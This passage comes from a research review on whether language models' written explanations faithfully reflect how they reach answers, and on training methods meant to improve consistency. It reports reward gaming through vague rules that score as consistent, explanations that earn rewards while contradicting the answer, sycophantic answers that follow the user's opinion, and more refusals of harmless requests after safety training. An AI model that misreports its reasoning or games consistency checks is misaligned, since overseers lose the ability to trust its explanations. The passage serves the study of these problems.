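| 14 billion | −0.25 | 90.0% | 0.819 |
| 32 billion | −0.44 | 93.0% | 0.835 |
| 72 billion | −0.47 | 95.6% | 0.876 |

The larger models tended to be more faithful but had worse TIGERScores. This is only weak evidence that better explanations are less faithful, because TIGERScore is a doubtful measure of quality and may penalize longer explanations, which have more room for errors. Human ratings don't support the conclusion that better explanations are more faithful either, since people rated the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models almost equally.

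The two tests of faithfulness can also contradict each other. After 4-bit compression with a method called GPTQ, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's explanations that passed the bias test on e-SNLI fell from 90.0% to 41.8%, while CC-SHAP rose from 0.819 to 0.895. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, compression with AWQ raised the bias test score slightly, from 87.0% to 88.6%, but lowered CC-SHAP from 0.741 to 0.469. Whether a researcher finds that quality and faithfulness rise and fall together could therefore depend on which test they choose.

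### Explanations that persuade other models

Human preferences are more closely related to a different property, which is whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same answer. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, researchers tested for this property by removing explicit statements of the answer from a model's reasoning and giving the rest to five models. On a set of medical calculations, agreement between the models rose from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66%. On a task of working out a rule from examples, it rose from 54% to 62%.

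Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated reasoning from four sources: two single models, GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, and two combinations in which two models proposed each sentence and a third chose between them. Sources that produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings, and agreement tracked the ratings better than accuracy did.

Four sources are too few to establish a correlation. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24, and the researchers also urge caution. However, size is not an obvious explanation, because both combinations used the same three models in different roles, yet people found one considerably easier to understand.

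This kind of agreement is closer to a measure of clarity than of faithfulness. Clear reasoning could easily please readers and lead other models to the same conclusion, even if the model that wrote it reached its answer another way. Much of the agreement was also on wrong answers. The study suggests that people can recognise explanations that communicate well, but it doesn't test whether those explanations describe how the model reached its answer.

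### Adding faithfulness to e-ViL

In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) proposed adding three measures of faithfulness to the e-ViL benchmark for explanations of images. The main one, Attribution-Similarity, uses much the same idea as CC-SHAP. It compares the parts of the image and text that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. The other two measure the effects of keeping only the inputs most relevant to the explanation and of removing those inputs.

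Ambsdorf modified a single model, e-UG, rather than comparing unrelated ones. e-UG had the highest e-ViL scores in 2021. The part of e-UG that writes explanations receives the question and the predicted answer directly, so it could invent a reason from those alone. Ambsdorf removed these redundant inputs step by step, expecting the explanations to depend more on the processing that had produced the answer.

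This worked only in part. On e-SNLI-VE, Attribution-Similarity rose with each removal for the text but not for the images. On VQA-X, it did not rise in this way for either. The three measures also did not necessarily agree with each other. Varying one model in this way largely avoids the problem of size, and would be a good way to test whether human ratings rise and fall with faithfulness. But that test first requires a measure of faithfulness that responds reliably to changes in the model that should affect it.

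### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other, but faithfulness concerns the internal process that produced them. Suppose a model answers yes to every question that begins "Is it hard to", and then writes a sensible reason. It would say that a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca because few people there eat pork, and it would also answer yes when asked about pork belly. The explanation would have perfect precision on the pork belly question, even though pork had no effect on either answer.

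More varied questions would expose this particular model, because its answers to "Is it easy to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find bread in Casablanca?" would not match its explanation. But no finite set of questions can rule out every alternative process, so passing the test shows only that the explanation predicts behaviour on similar questions.

CC-SHAP goes further than comparing answers, because it estimates how the input affected each output. But as Mayne and colleagues point out, it assumes that a faithful explanation should depend on the same parts of the input, to the same degree, as the answer does. This assumption may be wrong, because a model might choose its answer based on one word and then need the rest of the question to explain that choice in a grammatical sentence. A model could also use the same words for both the answer and the explanation and still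 misdescribe how it used them.

Mayne and colleagues take a more practical view, treating an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. For a doctor who wants to know how a model will assess the next patient, this may be all that matters, in which case Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is much weaker. The objection still applies when someone is looking for a hidden motive or bias that the test questions don't trigger. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from settings where models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning.

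They also criticise older tests for becoming less informative as models improve. Tests that add a misleading hint, for example, work only if the hint changes the model's answer. The bias test in the quantization study may be approaching this limit, since 95.6% of the largest Qwen2.5 model's explanations already passed.

### Edits that are too weak

Another common method is to change the input or the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If researchers alter a supposedly important step and the answer stays the same, they conclude that the answer did not depend on that step. This conclusion makes sense only if the change was large enough to warrant a different answer.

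Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, checked this for edited reasoning from a 2025 study. Each edit introduced a mistake into one step. For example, in reasoning about whether to wear sandals in snow, "Snow is cold, and it can be slippery" became "Snow is warm, and it can be very sticky". The other steps still included the points that sandals are for warm weather and that wearing them in snow makes the feet cold and wet.

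The team graded the strength of each edit from 0, for changes that don't interfere with the reasoning, to 3, for changes that clearly shift support to another answer. They used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge after confirming that its grades correlated with a human annotator's at about 0.89. In every dataset, more than half of the edits were graded 0 or 1. For most of the models that wrote the reasoning, less than 10% of the edits were graded 3.

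This could badly distort a measure of faithfulness. Suppose only 10 of 100 edits are strong enough that the answer should change, and a model changes its answer after only those 10. A researcher who expected 100 changes would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning 90% of the time. This could also create a false link between quality and faithfulness. An explanation that gives several independent reasons may be more convincing to people, and its conclusion should still hold if one of those reasons is wrong. A test that ignores the strength of edits would then score the better explanation as less faithful.

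Le and colleagues say their result applies to existing datasets in general, but all the edits came from one earlier study that changed a single step at a time. Other methods may produce stronger edits. The criticism also doesn't apply to the test by Chen and colleagues, because their annotators infer a specific answer to each new question, and that answer can be the same as the original.

Even after accounting for the strength of the edits, Le and colleagues found that the results depended on what they edited. On a set of science questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 changed its answer after 84% of strong edits to the question but only 29% of strong edits to its reasoning. The figures for strong edits to reasoning are less certain because there were so few such edits. Le and colleagues recommend comparing models only on the same type of edit.

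### Are the tests suitable for language models at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues object more broadly that existing tests rest on assumptions that don't hold for large language models. One is that a model will treat similar inputs similarly, but removing a comma or changing the capitalization can change a model's answer. A changed answer therefore doesn't always show that the edited content mattered. Random variation between runs and reliance on stored knowledge also complicate these tests.

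The results of Le and colleagues confirm that sensitivity to wording is a serious problem. Even when an edit to the question had a strength of 0, as a paraphrase does, models often changed their answers more than 20% of the time. This sensitivity may also explain some of the failures in tests like that of Chen and colleagues. For example, GPT-4 might have answered no about pork belly because of a quirk in the wording, and might have answered yes if the question had been worded slightly differently.

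Researchers can measure this instability and allow for it. Le and colleagues subtract the rate of changed answers after the weakest edits from the rate after the strongest. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly on the same questions to find out how well a perfect predictor could do. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the highest possible normalized gain was 77.8%, and the model's explanations produced 35.6%. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

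Whether a failure caused by random variation should count against an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Such a failure may be weak evidence about how the model reached its original answer, but a user who relied on the explanation would still have made a wrong prediction. Random changes in a model's answers would also lower precision for good and bad explanations alike, making any real connection between rated quality and the model's behaviour harder to see.

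## Can training or added knowledge reduce contradictions without lowering quality?

NILE, CAGE and WT5 differ in so many ways that we can learn little about how quality and consistency are related by comparing them. Changing a single model and measuring it before and after removes most of those differences. If the model contradicts itself less but its quality ratings stay the same, a quality score can't replace a test of consistency, because it wouldn't reflect the improvement.

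Answering this question requires measuring both contradictions and quality, which researchers rarely do. Of the six studies below, only two collected human ratings, and only Jang and colleagues counted contradictions between explanations.

### Adding facts to the input

Many of the contradictions that Jang and colleagues found conflict with common sense, so they tried supplying the models with common-sense facts. Their method, KNOW, takes the facts from ConceptNet, the knowledge base that eKnowIA also uses:

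1. Extract the entities from the fixed part of the input. In the dirt-bike premise, these include "dirt bike", "desert" and "air".
2. Find every ConceptNet triplet that contains each entity.
3. Score the triplets and keep the best one for each entity.
4. Turn these triplets into text and add them to the input after the word "Context:".

The score of triplet *j* is

*s*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ × *N* / *N*ᵣ

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight that ConceptNet gives the triplet, *N*ᵣ is the number of retrieved triplets with the same relation, and *N* is a total that is the same for all of an entity's triplets. The formula favours rare relations. If KNOW retrieves eight "RelatedTo" triplets and two "IsA" triplets, a "RelatedTo" triplet with a weight of 2 scores *N*/4, while an "IsA" triplet with a weight of only 1 scores *N*/2 and ranks higher.

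For the dirt-bike premise, KNOW added the facts that a dirt bike is a motorcycle and that air has oxygen, along with an irrelevant fact about the verb "desert". WT5 then predicted "entailment" for both hypotheses and generated the same explanation for each, "A dirt bike is a motorbike."

The table shows the results before and after adding KNOW. An asterisk marks changes in ratings and contradiction rates that were significant in the team's t-tests.

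| | Human rating | Success rate | Hit rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI: NILE | 0.80 → 0.82 | 3.13% → 2.42%* | 2.27% → 1.99%* | 90.7% → 90.9% |
| e-SNLI: WT5-base | 0.76 → 0.80* | 12.88% → 11.45% | 1.70% → 1.19%* | 90.6% → 90.9% |
| Cos-E: WT5-base | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.95% → 0.84%* | 0.12% → 0.09%* | 65.1% → 65.5% |
| Cos-E: CAGE | 0.43 → 0.44 | 0.42% → 0.11%* | 0.06% → 0.01%* | 61.4% → 62.6% |

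Both contradiction rates fell in all four comparisons, and every rating rose slightly. In the earlier comparison between different models, however, those with higher ratings mostly had higher contradiction rates.

Fewer contradictions can explain only part of the rise in quality ratings. For WT5-base on e-SNLI, the success rate fell by 1.43 percentage points. Even if the explanation's rating had risen from 0 to 1 in each of those cases, the average would have risen by only 0.014, about a third of the observed 0.04. The share is about the same or lower in the other comparisons. The rest of the increase must have another cause, such as more accurate explanations or chance.

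The ratings also poorly reflected how much consistency had improved. On Cos-E, CAGE's success rate fell by about three quarters and WT5-base's by only 12%, but both models' ratings rose by 0.01.

The Cos-E changes are small in absolute terms, from four affected questions to one for CAGE and from nine to eight for WT5-base. It is hard to see how a test on 950 questions could find either change significant. The e-SNLI evidence is stronger, with about 70 fewer affected instances for NILE and 140 fewer for WT5-base.

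Jang and colleagues also report that KNOW resolved 58% of the original contradictory cases, and that 20% of the cases found afterwards were new. For every 100 original cases, 42 would remain and about 10 new ones would appear, so the total would fall by nearly half. But in three of the four comparisons, the success rate fell by only 11% to 23%. The team may have counted cases differently for the two sets of figures. "Resolved" means only that eKnowIA no longer found a contradiction for that instance.

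It isn't clear how much the content of the added facts mattered. Given a premise about a dog looking at water, NILE explained one answer with "A dog is not a bird" and another with "A dog is a bird". After KNOW added the fact that a dog is distinct from a cat, the second explanation became "A dog looking at water does not imply a bird is near water." Jang and colleagues suggest the model inferred that dogs also differ from other animals. But almost any added text can change a model's output, and they did not try adding random facts for comparison.

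Leakage between KNOW and eKnowIA is a less likely explanation. When eKnowIA searched the modified models for contradictions, it reused only 0.3% of KNOW's triplets on e-SNLI and none on Cos-E.

Some of the selected facts were useless. For a premise about a family feeling ocean waves at their feet, KNOW added that feet have fingerprints. WT5-base still generated an explanation for one answer that the waves imply the family is at the beach, and an explanation for another that the waves imply the family is not.

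### Fine-tuning on consistent examples

In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a model on examples of consistent explanations instead of adding facts to each input. To build the examples, they had GPT-4 read a question and its explanation, then write related questions that the explanation could answer. Claude 2 answered those questions, with instructions to follow the original explanation even if it was wrong.

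In the paper's example, the explanation for why sparrows can fly is "all birds can fly". The matching explanation for a question about penguins is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". The two explanations are consistent, but a rater who knew that penguins can't fly would reject the second.

The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on four question sets, three of them medical. They measured how consistent the model's explanations were with its behaviour, using the precision score from the earlier work on counterfactual simulatability. Average precision rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on those four sets and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven new ones. Average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 58.8% on the original four and from 66.5% to 68.8% on the new sets, although it fell by about 3 to 4 points on three of the new sets.

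Some of the accuracy gains may come from using stronger models to write the training data. When Llama 2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4% but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

Chen and colleagues list plausibility as a separate property of explanations, but they did not have anyone rate it. One of their examples shows how a rating could miss an improvement in consistency. When asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*, the model explained its answer with the two release dates. After training, it gave the same dates and only wrote out the full titles, so a rater who saw only the explanation would have had almost no reason to change the score. But the model's consistency on related questions rose from 0.06 to 0.95, because its answers to those questions had changed.

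### Training explanations to reflect what influenced the answer

Other methods try to make explanations more faithful. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses preference training. For each question, the model wrote an answer and five explanations. The researchers estimated how much each input word influenced the answer and each explanation, as CC-SHAP does but with faster methods. They then ranked the words by influence and trained the model to prefer the explanation whose ranking best matched the answer's over the one whose ranking matched it worst.

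With LIME as the estimation method, the average rank correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ECQA rose from 0.182 to 0.206. The average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.050 to 0.079. Accuracy changed little, from 70.3% to 69.7%, and human plausibility ratings stayed near the top of their three-point scale. Training only on the best explanations, without the worst ones for contrast, lowered the average correlation to 0.107.

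Here too, a consistency score rose while ratings hardly moved, but the score itself is doubtful. The gains under LIME did not carry over to a second, gradient-based method of estimating influence. When both methods ranked the same five explanations, they chose the same best one only about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would agree about as often, though the researchers call this moderate agreement. The training may therefore have raised LIME scores without making the model's explanations much more faithful.

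Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a more direct test, inserting either a word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into a question and checking whether the model's answer changed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward an explanation for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out otherwise.

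The training data came from e-SNLI and Social IQA, a set of questions about social situations. The score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. The new datasets in the table are StrategyQA and ComVE, another commonsense dataset.

| | Training datasets, unseen questions | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, inserted words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
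| Qwen3 8B, inserted words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B, hints | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large, but only Qwen3 with hints did equally well on new ones. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither plausibility nor changes in task accuracy. They also calculated influence from the original model's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the answers during training.

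An explanation can also earn the reward by mentioning the added word without explaining the model's answer. One question was about what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would do next. Adding the odd word "tutorially" to one option led a trained model to choose a different option, that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. The model mentioned "tutorially" in its explanation, so it earned the reward, but it also wrote that Remy would not worry about accuracy, which contradicts its answer.

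In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained a model by rewarding reasoning, written before its answer, that helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed input. In one version, they added a cue to the question, such as a professor's opinion, and the second model predicted the first model's answer to the question without the cue. If the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence.

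On SNLI, the second model correctly detected a cue's influence in 87% of cases, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. With more varied changes to the question, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The model's own task accuracy usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points.

Hase and Potts did not collect quality ratings, but one of their examples suggests that this kind of training could lower them. The model was asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to have eaten a donut that her husband was saving. The prompt included the user's opinion that it was not. Before training, the model agreed with the user and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was unacceptable, then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no.

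The new reasoning reveals more about why the model answered no, but it justifies that answer less well. A rater answering e-ViL's question would probably prefer the original. When a model has a bad reason for its answer, an explanation that gives the real reason may have to score lower on quality.

### Training stated rules and behaviour to agree

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained more general explanations. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to state its rule for handling a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination. Separately, they gave it a request from that category. Eight copies of the model, each prompted with a different ethical outlook, then judged whether the response followed the rule. Reinforcement learning could change the rules to fit the responses, the responses to fit the rules, or both.

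The team used 756 training examples from SpecEval, a dataset of requests that test whether models follow their principles. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 new borderline requests, and calculated the normalized gain introduced by Mayne and colleagues. The original model's rules made the predictions slightly worse, with a gain of −9%. After training, the gain rose to 81%.

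Training the responses instead made the model safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate of successful attacks fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. But the model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%, and its rules became less useful for prediction, with a gain of −29%. Training both gave intermediate results, with a gain of 66% and an attack success rate of 3.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within about 2 points of the original 62% in every version. Pres and colleagues did not have people rate the rules.

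### Being consistent by saying little

A model can satisfy a consistency objective without giving useful explanations. In early versions of Self-CTRL, the model often gave "be safe" as its rule for every category. Almost any response can count as following that rule, so the rule gets a high consistency score but doesn't help anyone predict when the model will refuse.

Pres and colleagues asked for concrete criteria covering what the model would and would not write, and used judges with different ethical outlooks because they are more likely to disagree about a vague rule. When training responses, they also penalised refusals that the rule did not require, since a model could otherwise be perfectly consistent by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so.

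These precautions did not fully work. In one example, the trained model had to describe how it handles requests about AI capabilities and human control over AI. It said it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or describe suicide methods. It then wrote a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. All eight judges accepted the response, despite instructions to reject any rule irrelevant to the request.

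The rule is specific but about the wrong subject. It helps a reader predict that the model will write the policy, since the policy has nothing to do with hacking or suicide, but it arguably describes how the model handles requests about AI control less well than the original rule did. Rules like this may also have contributed to another of the study's results. Gemini wrote requests that the model's rules implied it would refuse, and the share the model refused rose from 36% to 92% after rule training. If the new rules forbid only extreme requests, which the model would have refused anyway, this test becomes easier to pass.

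Qwen3 8B rarely refused the requests in its training data, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. Pres and colleagues recommend training on enough requests that the model refuses and enough that it complies with.

Vagueness is easier to prevent when an explanation is a number. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model to simulate flips of biased coins and to state each coin's probability of heads, *p*. For a sequence of *h* heads and *t* tails, the reward was

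[*h* ln *p* + *t* ln(1 − *p*)] / (*h* + *t*)

If a coin lands heads 70 times out of 100, stating a probability of 0.7 earns a reward of −0.61, while the noncommittal answer 0.5 earns −0.69. So the model can improve its reward only by being more accurate. For coins left out of this training, the *R*² between stated and simulated probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Rules stated in ordinary language cannot be scored as exactly.

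The other studies only partly check for vagueness. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between an explanation's length and its consistency, so the model could not raise its score just by writing less. But a long explanation can also be vague, and precision does not measure how many questions an explanation covers. In one of their examples, though, the trained model gave a more precise explanation in place of an overgeneralisation about when television series end.

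Cheah and colleagues used equal numbers of influential and irrelevant insertions, so a model that never mentioned them would have a correlation of zero. They also confirmed that the trained models were not simply copying more of the question. But the explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion, and the researchers warn that this may remove context a human overseer needs.

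Hase and Potts have a stronger safeguard against generic reasoning. For their more varied questions, they chose cases in which the second model's own answer differed from the first model's, so generic reasoning would usually leave the second model with the wrong prediction. Rewriting the reasoning also barely changed its average length, from 137 words to 133, whereas reinforcement learning alone increased it to 187.

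Neither *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* nor the KNOW study checks specifically for vagueness. NILE's new explanation about the dog and the water follows a stock pattern, "X does not imply Y", and makes no claim about what a dog is, so it removes the contradiction partly by claiming less. Human raters may not notice this, because the explanation is true and supports its label. Pres and colleagues likewise found that the vague rules sounded reasonable. To detect vagueness, a study would need to measure both how many other questions an explanation helps a reader answer and how often those answers are right.
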